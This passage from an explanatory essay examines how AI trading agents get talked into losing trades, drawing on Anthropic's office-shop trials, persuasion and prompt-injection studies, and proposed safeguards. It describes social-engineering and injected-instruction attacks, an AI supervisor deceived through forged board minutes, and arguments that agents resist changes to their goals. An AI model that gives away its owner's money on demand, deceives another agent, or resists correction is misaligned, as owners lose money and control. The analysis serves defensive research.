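| New preference | Mostly unchanged | B |
| New role | Many change together | A, if the message restores the usual role |
| Wish to comply | Unchanged unless the conversation suggests otherwise | A |

Evidence from inside the models gives some support to the idea of a new role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) found a pattern of internal activity in Google's Gemma-3-27B that predicted which tasks the model would choose. The pattern ranked harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model was in its usual role as an assistant, but the ranking reversed when a prompt gave it an evil persona. Strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for another could raise the model's chance of choosing the first from about 1% to 99%.

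They could also make the model choose tasks that went against its persona, and they take this as evidence that the pattern isn't just obedience to the prompt. They found no clear sign of an underlying preference that stayed the same across all the personas. These personas came from explicit instructions, but *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models can also drift away from the assistant role during certain kinds of natural conversation.

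Other results fit the explanation that models prefer to do what they are asked. In Arike and colleagues' simulation, pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Reminders of the goal also reduce drift, as this explanation predicts. But it does not easily account for the two models that ignored their new instructions. They may have taken their own earlier trades as a sign of what the user wanted. But if any feature of a conversation can count as a request, the explanation fits every possible choice, as do preferences over whole histories when they can be described in unlimited detail.

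The clearest evidence of a new preference is that persuasion changed which tools Geng and colleagues' models chose, as well as the opinions the models stated. But the tool-choice tasks were about the same subjects as the persuasion, so they can't rule out the other explanations. Different models may also change for different reasons. For instance, copying random strings is hard to describe as either a new taste or a wish to help.

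An exploiter can profit in all three cases, but the effort required may differ. The exploiter might need fresh arguments before every swap to give an agent a new preference, but only a new request if the agent just wants to comply. A compliant agent could pay for both swaps and still do what it preferred each time, so the owner whose money it spent would bear the loss.

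## AI agents talked into losing trades

In 2025, Anthropic gave one of its AI models real money and a small shop to run in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, helped set up the project. Employees could bargain with the agent as much as they liked, and many of them tried to make it misbehave. The project shows what kinds of bad deals people could get the agent to accept, but not exactly why it accepted them, because there was no control group.

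### The office shop

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, which Willison reproduces in part in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment.

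Anthropic reported in June 2025 that customers had talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days.

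The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month, according to *AI Runs the Store* in the newsletter AI Central. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

Some of these losses had nothing to do with a change in preferences. Claudius priced the cubes too low because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also passed up a profit without anyone persuading it to. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink), which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

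The discounts are more interesting because Claudius changed its policy and then changed it back. Of the four kinds of change (true information, a false belief, a new taste or a different active goal), the last fits best. A customer who asks for cheaper crisps isn't telling the agent anything new about crisps, and Anthropic suspects the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Claudius may have been trying to help when a customer wanted a favour, and to make a profit when an employee brought up the shop's finances. But it may instead have forgotten its decision. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it had to rely on notes, and Anthropic says memory was a substantial problem.

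Whichever explanation is right, this was one-way extraction in reverse, because buyers lowered the price the seller would accept and then kept the goods. It would have been a money pump only if a customer had sold something back to the shop. Suppose a cube cost the shop $80 and a customer talked Claudius into selling it for $60. If the customer then pointed out how popular cubes were and sold it back for $75, the shop would have the same cube and $15 less. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone doing this.

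### Newer models in the same job

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and an AI supervisor called Seymour Cash. Losing weeks largely disappeared. Employees grew tired of asking for discounts and tried other things, such as buying gold bars below the market price, presumably to resell them.

An engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Claudius and Seymour both liked the idea. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the shop would pay the engineer the difference if the price rose and receive it if the price fell. Then another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the deal. True information reversed the decision here, and it probably saved the shop from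 some trouble.

A false belief caused a stranger episode. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take control back. The shop lost no money, but anyone who controlled it could presumably have set its prices.

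### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern described the result in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). According to a Hebrew version of her article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, the trial began in mid-November and lasted three weeks. Claudius started with a budget of $1,000 and could eventually spend up to $80 on a purchase without asking anyone.

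The first version stuck to its rules while only a handful of employees were in the chat. Then almost 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a temporary giveaway. Of the four kinds of change, this is closest to a change of active goal, since sharing its stock would be a natural goal for a communist vending machine. It could also be a new role, which would explain why Claudius took on a history and politics along with the goal. Such a change can be easy to cause, but this one took Long more than 140 messages.

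The next change seems to have been easier. Rob Barry, the Journal's head of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a made-up company rule and had to stop charging, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). All prices dropped to zero. This was deception, since Barry gave the agent a false belief about what it was allowed to do. But the lie came after Long's giveaway, and agents tend to continue patterns in their own history, so it might not have worked as well on the first day.

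The Russian science commentator Nikolai Grinko recounts that Seymour ended the free distribution. Long then produced forged papers, including minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the papers, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Seymour resisted for a while and then gave in, and everything became free again.

Claudius therefore went from charging nothing to charging and back, which is the kind of reversal a money pump needs. But goods moved only from the shop to the newsroom. Its return to charging also suggests that it hadn't acquired a lasting preference for giving goods away. It followed the most recent message that seemed authoritative, which fits a wish to comply better than a new preference.

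The closest thing to a money pump was the purchase of a PlayStation 5. According to Grinko, Claudius first declared that it would not order one under any circumstances. Reporters later persuaded it that it needed one for marketing, and it bought the console and gave it away. It began and ended without a PlayStation but had lost the price of one, much like the agent that buys a bicycle for $15 and sells it back for $11. However, Grinko says Claudius ordered the console after prices had already dropped to zero. If that is right, the reporters had to change its mind only once, about buying the console, because it was already giving everything away. They also seem to have relied on a false claim about marketing, and they never repeated this.

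*AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) reports that the shop ended more than $1,000 in debt, although Stern's headline gives the loss only as hundreds of dollars. Deception explains the most damaging episodes, and being deceived isn't evidence of incoherent preferences. An employee given convincing board minutes might also have stopped charging.

### Persuasion and deception between agents

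Persuasion can be easier to separate from deception in a controlled experiment than in a newsroom. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed one AI agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion. In one test, the two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. In three others, one agent asked the other to approve something that broke a written policy, such as code with a security flaw.

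| Instruction | Got its preferred meeting time | Ended without a meeting | Rise in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 18.9 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 31.2 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 5.7 |

Agents that negotiated fairly got their preferred time in 2.7% of runs. Persuasion made this outcome about 13 times as common, but it also caused many negotiations to fail, usually because the persuader turned down a compromise the other agent offered. Smith and colleagues gave a preferred time 1 point, an acceptable time half a point, and a bad time or no meeting zero. Persuasion barely raised the average score, while deception raised it by 0.29 points. Among negotiations that ended in a meeting, persuaders got their preferred time in 56% and deceivers in 80%.

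Smith and colleagues told the persuaders not to make things up, but 57% of their conversations in the approval tests contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when the agent wasn't asked to influence anyone. Leaving out conversations that broke the rules reduces the rise only slightly, from 18.9 points to 17.7. But some of the rise may come from asking again, because persuaders could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

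Threats were the least effective tactic in the approval tests. When the second agent rejected a request after a threat, it usually pointed out the threat and said it was irrelevant to the decision. It had more trouble with lies, perhaps because it couldn't recognise them. In the code reviews, many approvals relied on claims about how the software would run, which neither agent could check.

Smith and colleagues define persuasion as making the target prefer the requested action. That would be an induced preference shift, but the experiment recorded only the target's decisions. An agent might agree to meet on Tuesday because it now prefers Tuesday, because it has changed its beliefs about its user's diary, or because it wants to finish the negotiation. A money pump could work in all three cases, but the exploiter would need a different method for each to bring the agent back to Monday.

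### Instructions hidden in a message

An injected instruction is text in a message or product description that poses as a command the agent should obey. It changes whose orders the agent thinks it is following, and it can do this without changing what the agent believes about the goods or how much it wants them.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, compared injected instructions with other kinds of pressure in the benchmark SovereignNegotiation-Bench. An AI agent negotiates for a simulated person over things like refunds, bills and second-hand sales. The person sets a limit (the worst deal they would accept) and tells the agent which facts to keep private and when to ask permission. The other side's offers follow a fixed formula. Liu ran each of 252 situations with seven tactics. Four of them change only what the other side writes, so Liu could measure the effect of the words alone.

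Liu tested 17 models whose developers publish their parameters. Injected instructions made agents breach a duty to the person they represented 16 percentage points more often than in a cooperative negotiation. Asking for private information on a pretext raised breaches by 4 points. False urgency and an invented legal or policy limit had no statistically significant effect. (The averages hide a lot of variation. For 9 of the 17 models, injection wasn't the most effective pressure.)

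Agents could also lose money without changing their preferences. In one case, an agent was seeking a credit on an internet bill for a customer who would accept $145 or more. The agent revealed this to the company, which settled at exactly $145. Liu tested the effect of such a disclosure on a simple program that otherwise negotiated well. The program normally got 70% of the available gain, but it got nothing when Liu added one sentence revealing its limit. Real opponents may exploit a known limit less often than Liu's formula, which always does.

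*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested similar tactics in a simulated market built by Microsoft. Customers' agents looked for restaurant meals or building work, and some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injected instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

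Deception worked better in some studies than in others. It was the most effective method for Smith and colleagues, while Liu's invented limits had no effect and the fake awards in the simulated market fooled mainly weaker models. The difference may be that Smith and colleagues' deceivers could choose lies to suit the target and defend them over several messages. Liu's false claims came from a template, and the fake awards were fixed text that every customer's agent saw. Long and Barry, like Smith and colleagues' deceivers, chose their lies for one particular agent. A lie adapted to its target is probably more dangerous than a stock phrase, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

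An exploiter who can inject instructions hardly needs a money pump, because they could order the agent to hand over $6 as easily as they could order it to make both $3 swaps. The agent's owner would lose the same amount either way, but the transfer doesn't rely on the agent's preferences, so it is closer to theft. An exploiter might still prefer the swaps if a plain transfer would attract attention.

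### The choice of model and the wording of the appeal

An agent might give away its owner's money because the other side was persuasive or because the agent was easy to persuade. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, separated these explanations by having 15 agents play each other as both holder and requester. In each of 1,049 games, the holder started with $100 and was told to keep as much as it reasonably could. The requester then had up to ten turns to raise money for a cause, without threats or deception.

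The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in how much changed hands, and the identity of the agent asking for it explained 2%. Much of this gap came from a few extreme agents. Without three holders that never lost and two agents that the researchers had trained to be persuasive, the figures were 22% and 4%. The best requester still raised 25 percentage points more on average than the worst, but the average amount given away differed by 84 points between holders.

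The researchers also varied the appeal, with half the requesters speaking for one identifiable person and half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. This affected the messages, which named a person 80% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. But requesters raised 19.8% of the money when asking for individuals and 22.0% when asking for groups, and the researchers could rule out all but a small effect. This was only one change of wording, and other features of the messages, such as asking for a specific sum, did help predict the result.

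Most holders either gave nothing or gave a lot once they had started. Those whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50. Holders that usually refused the first request lost less overall. An exploiter could therefore learn quickly and with little effort which agents were worth pursuing.

A habit of refusing would also stop the pump with goods A and B, but it isn't foresight. In Sadab and colleagues' game, the holder never gets anything for its money, so it follows its instructions best by refusing every request. But a shop that refused every offer would sell nothing. Claudius lost money both by agreeing too readily and by passing up the $100 offer for Irn-Bru.

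Training can unintentionally make an agent easier to talk out of its money. Sadab and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, which taught it to make requests but contained almost no refusals. When it was the one holding money, it then gave away 84% of it, up from 12% before the training. A company that trains an agent to sell could therefore make it much easier to exploit when it buys.

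The other studies also find large differences between models. In Liu's benchmark, the best model got the right outcome without breaching a duty in 75% of cases, and the worst in 6%. Liu also mentions pilots at Anthropic in which AI agents traded on employees' behalf. Better models got better prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference.

Still, the persuader can matter more than it did in Sadab and colleagues' game. In another test by Smith and colleagues, one research agent tried to steer another agent in an unproductive direction. Three persuading models greatly increased how often the other agent changed direction, while several others had little or no effect. These agents worked together over a longer conversation, which gave a capable persuader more material to use. Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that requesters might have more influence if they could supply evidence or use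 tools.

A strong model can also have weaknesses unrelated to persuasion. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested took the first proposal 60–100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation, but in some conditions it took the first proposal every time. Competition between traders protects an agent only if the agent compares their offers. An agent that takes the first offer might pay an exploiter $3 to swap B back for A, even if a rival would do it for free a moment later.

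### The missing return trade

Like the experiments on people, these four studies did not include a full cycle of preference shifts and trades. Smith and colleagues' agents made one decision about a meeting or an approval. Sadab and colleagues' holders gave money away and got no goods they could later return. Liu's negotiations ended with a single agreement, and agents in the simulated market bought a meal or hired a contractor and never resold anything. The studies show that other agents can change what an AI agent does, but they don't show that the same agent would then pay to undo it.

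To see what a second shift might be worth, suppose that the success rates for meeting times carried over to the pump with A and B. The first swap needs no persuasion. If each later shift succeeds with probability p and the exploiter stops at the first failure, $3 swaps bring in an average of

3 / (1 − p)

dollars before the cost of the messages. That is about $4.71 with persuasion and $9.90 with deception. The exploiter would complete at least one circle 36% of the time with persuasion and 70% of the time with deception. These figures are only illustrative, since agreeing to a meeting time isn't the same as paying for a swap. The success rate might also fall as the agent noticed that it was buying back something it had just sold, or rise if it tended to repeat what it had done before.

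An experiment could show which of these happens. Researchers can save an AI agent's conversation after the first swap and rerun it many times from that point, with and without a persuasive message, which would give them a better comparison than they could get with a person. They could also remove the first swap from some copies' records to test whether remembering it helps the agent avoid a losing trade. Claudius resumed its discounts within days of deciding to stop them, so an agent that works from notes might pay for the same round trip more than once.

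## Safeguards for people and AI agents

An agent that forgets its last trade can still avoid paying twice for the same round trip if someone else has made the trades reversible, capped its spending or kept a record of its trades. Different safeguards interrupt different steps of the pump with goods A and B, and some have stronger evidence than others.

### Undoing the first trade

Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, someone who buys goods online, by phone or from a salesman at the door generally has 14 days after delivery to withdraw without giving a reason. The seller must refund the price, though the buyer may have to pay for return postage.

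Suppose a rule like this covered swaps. The agent pays $3 to exchange A for B, and four days later the exploiter persuades it to prefer A again. Instead of paying for a second swap, the agent can cancel the first one and get back A and its $3. The exploiter therefore has to wait until the 14 days are over.

The right works only if the buyer wants to use it in time. The customer who paid $15 for the advertised lamp has no reason to return it while she values it at $16. If the advertisement's effect fades after ten days, she can get her money back, but if it fades after twenty, she is left with a lamp worth $10 to her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions had gone after five to ten months, but they didn't measure it at two weeks. Salvi and colleagues' book buyers are a discouraging sign, since most of those who had turned down the dollar kept their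 book even after learning which books were sponsored. (E-books are also a gap in the law, because a buyer can lose the right to withdraw by agreeing to an immediate download.)

Withdrawal may be more useful when an AI agent shops for someone. The exploiter has changed the agent's preference but not its owner's, so the owner can review the week's purchases and return the bad ones. But the directive protects only consumers, so a business like Claudius's shop would have to negotiate its own right to cancel.

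### Limits that the conversation can't move

An owner can also set limits before the agent talks to anyone. If the agent's payment software blocks spending of more than $5 in total on swaps, the second $3 fee won't go through, however the agent's preferences change. A limit of $5 per trade wouldn't help, because every $3 swap would pass.

A limit gives little protection if the agent can lift it, as Claudius showed when it decided to stop offering discount codes and soon resumed. For the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic withheld some decisions from Claudius. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check its purchases. It could collect money from customers before ordering, and the inventory system always showed it what each item had cost. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and counts this among the changes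 that helped most, although customers paid more and waited longer.

The limits on Claudius loosened during the newsroom trial. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius needed human approval for its orders until it got an $80 allowance. At $80 an order, it could spend its whole $1,000 budget in 13 orders. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so a person presumably approved that order, and an approval rule gives no protection if the approver accepts every request.

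Limits also have drawbacks. A cap that stops a bad trade will also stop a bargain of the same size, and an opponent who learns the limit can aim for it, as the internet company did in Liu's benchmark.

### Checking the net position

A more selective safeguard is a record of the agent's holdings over time and the total it had paid at each point. Before each trade, software checks the record for a time when the agent had the same holdings the trade would leave it with, but had paid less in total. If there is one, the agent is about to pay to return to holdings it already had.

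| Step | Holding | Total paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $0 | |
| First swap | B | $3 | No earlier entry for B |
| Second swap, proposed | A | $6 | Flag: the agent held A at $0 |

The flag appears before the agent pays the second fee. If the owner then refuses the trade, the agent keeps B and has paid $3 instead of $6. The check requires no information about preferences, and it also catches the exploiter who buys the agent's bicycle for $11 and sells it back for $15.

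But the check misses one-way extraction. The lamp customer starts with no lamp and ends up with one, having paid $15. No earlier entry includes a lamp, so the record looks the same whether she found a bargain or fell for a misleading advertisement. The check would also miss the coffee drinker's losses, because it has to ignore things people use up, or it would flag every taxi ride.

It can also raise false alarms. The woman who pays to change shirts every weekend would trigger it each Monday, so the software should ask the owner about a flagged trade rather than block it automatically. Blocking could also do harm. The agent that pays $1 to leave the shop with A still has A but less money, which triggers the flag. If the software blocks that payment, the agent stays and trades A for B, which is a worse trade but doesn't trigger the flag.

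An exploiter could try to evade the check by returning a slightly different A, perhaps in another colour, so somebody has to decide which goods count as the same. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, which should also cover every trader it deals with, since two shops can together complete a cycle of trades that neither would see in its own books.

This check remains a proposal. The closest thing in practice is Claudius's inventory display, but Anthropic also changed the model, other tools and the instructions, so the display may have contributed little to the shop's recovery.

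### A second agent as supervisor

Anthropic hoped that Seymour Cash, the AI supervisor, would stop Claudius from giving things away. Seymour prohibited sales at margins below 50% and required its approval for all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half.

The other figures are less encouraging. Seymour turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up all the revenue where a discount would have given up only part. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite Seymour's supervision. It notes that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

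Suppose a persuader has a 30% chance of winning over an agent and the same chance of winning over its supervisor. If the chances are independent, both will give in only 9% of the time. If whatever persuades one also persuades the other, both will give in 30% of the time, and the supervisor adds no protection.

In the newsroom, Seymour helped for a while. Stern reports that after Seymour ended the free promotion, Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special requests. But the forged board papers that later persuaded Seymour came through Claudius. Seymour relied on the agent it was meant to supervise for information and had no independent way to check whether the board existed.

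A better supervisor might use a different model and never read the persuader's messages. It would see only the proposed trade, the spending limits and the record of past holdings. It would miss good reasons for an exception, but a person could handle those cases.

### Training models to resist and to accept

The safeguards described so far don't make the agent harder to persuade. Developers could train it to resist persuasion, but an agent that resists all persuasion can't learn from others. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to teach models to do both.

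They had two small models argue about trivia questions and recorded the different ways each argument could go. Each reply got a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer later in the branches that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, using equal numbers of examples in which the better reply held firm and in which it gave way. For comparison, they trained other models only on examples of holding firm. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tested:

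| Training | Kept a right answer under pressure | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

In this test, resistance training made the model reject most valid corrections and did not help it keep right answers. That may be partly because the model learned to refuse to answer at all in some training runs. Balanced training made the model better at both accepting valid corrections and keeping right answers.

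Later tests suggest that this success is hard to repeat. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and tested it with three rounds of persuasion. On safety questions, resistance training cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 94% to under 1%, but it also cut the share of valid corrections the model accepted from 72% to 1.2%. With balanced training, the model abandoned 14% of its right answers and accepted 70% of valid corrections. But on knowledge questions, the balanced model still abandoned 74% of its right answers.

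Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave models either a bare objection or real evidence, such as a passage from Wikipedia. In one case, training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand objections made it give in 33 percentage points less often, but also made it correct itself about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Training models both to withstand objections and to correct themselves when shown evidence failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

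The same pattern appears in newer and larger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 looks much harder to fool partly because it also rejected correct suggestions.

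Giving a model room to think may help more than making it stubborn. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had to reply briefly, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With about ten times as much space, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. If a model starts with a share a of right answers, corrects a share c of its wrong ones and abandons a share k of its right ones, an objection raises its accuracy when

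a < c / (c + k)

For the longer replies, the model started at 66%, below the threshold of about 76%, so objections helped. But this assumes that people object equally often to right and wrong answers. An exploiter would object only when the agent was about to make a good decision, so only k would matter.

All of these tests also use questions with right answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that one of their balanced models switched answers when it already considered the other answer likely and its own unlikely. This could protect an agent from a lie about a bicycle's gears, but an exploiter could change the agent's tastes, or which of its goals is active, using only true statements. Training an agent to resist such changes would require examples in which the right response depends on what the owner wants.

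### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The law can also forbid the persuasion itself. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that all these conditions must hold.

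The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act's list of prohibited practices has since grown from eight to ten. *Chapter II*, a guide to the law, gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. It could therefore cover recommenders and chatbots that learn to manipulate people from clicks or ratings, but a court would have to decide when a learned technique counts as "purposefully manipulative".

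Money pumps would often fall below the Act's harm threshold, so much one-way extraction would remain legal. The recitals count sufficiently important damage to financial interests as significant harm, but a loss of $6 is unlikely to qualify. The article also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that taking $6 from each of a million people is significant. The European Commission's guidelines, which Wiggin notes are not binding, are lenient about some milder cases. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists AI companions designed to be engaging, without manipulation or deception, among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, and adds that personalised advertising isn't inherently manipulative.

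The article also protects people from AI systems and not the other way round, so it wouldn't cover the reporters who talked Claudius out of its stock. If one AI agent deceived another into a losing trade, a lawyer would have to argue that the deception had distorted the behaviour of the person whose money was at stake.

### Guarding preferences against the owner

An agent that protects its preferences from exploiters may also protect them from its owner. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that most goal-seeking systems will try to keep their goals unchanged. In his example, an agent that loves books has a reason to prevent any alteration that would make it enjoy burning them, because the result would be a disaster by its present goal. The argument applies equally when the owner wants to change the goal because it was a mistake.

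Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this risk, which is that a model that resists persuasion may also become harder to control. An owner can reduce the conflict by having the agent accept changes to its goal only through a channel that customers and traders can't use. Forged board minutes would then fail, however convincing. But the channel only helps the agent identify genuine instructions, and an agent that wants to keep its goal may still resist them.

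Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examine a way to remove that motive. They consider an agent with a shutdown button, but the same calculation covers any change of goal. Write U₁ for the agent's original utility function and U₂ for the one it has after the change. If the change happens, the designers add a correction to its score:

θ = E[U₁ | no change, a] − E[U₂ | change, a]

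Here E is the expected value and a is what the agent does beforehand. The correction exactly offsets the difference between the two cases, so the agent expects the same score either way and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

But the agent then chooses as if the change will never happen, because its expected score for an action a is always E[U₁ | no change, a]. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into other agents it creates. None of the designs they consider meets all their requirements.

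An exploiter can also take advantage of this indifference. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 if its owner leaves it alone, and 6 by its new goal if its owner changes it, so the correction is 4. An exploiter offers it one cent today for a promise to pay $5 if the change happens. If each dollar counts as one point under both goals, the agent would score 10.01 without the change. With the change it would score 1.01, but the correction rises to 9 and brings it back to 10.01. The agent therefore accepts, and it would also accept if the promise were for $500. The correction changes only the agent's score, so an owner who changes the agent's goal still has to pay the exploiter.
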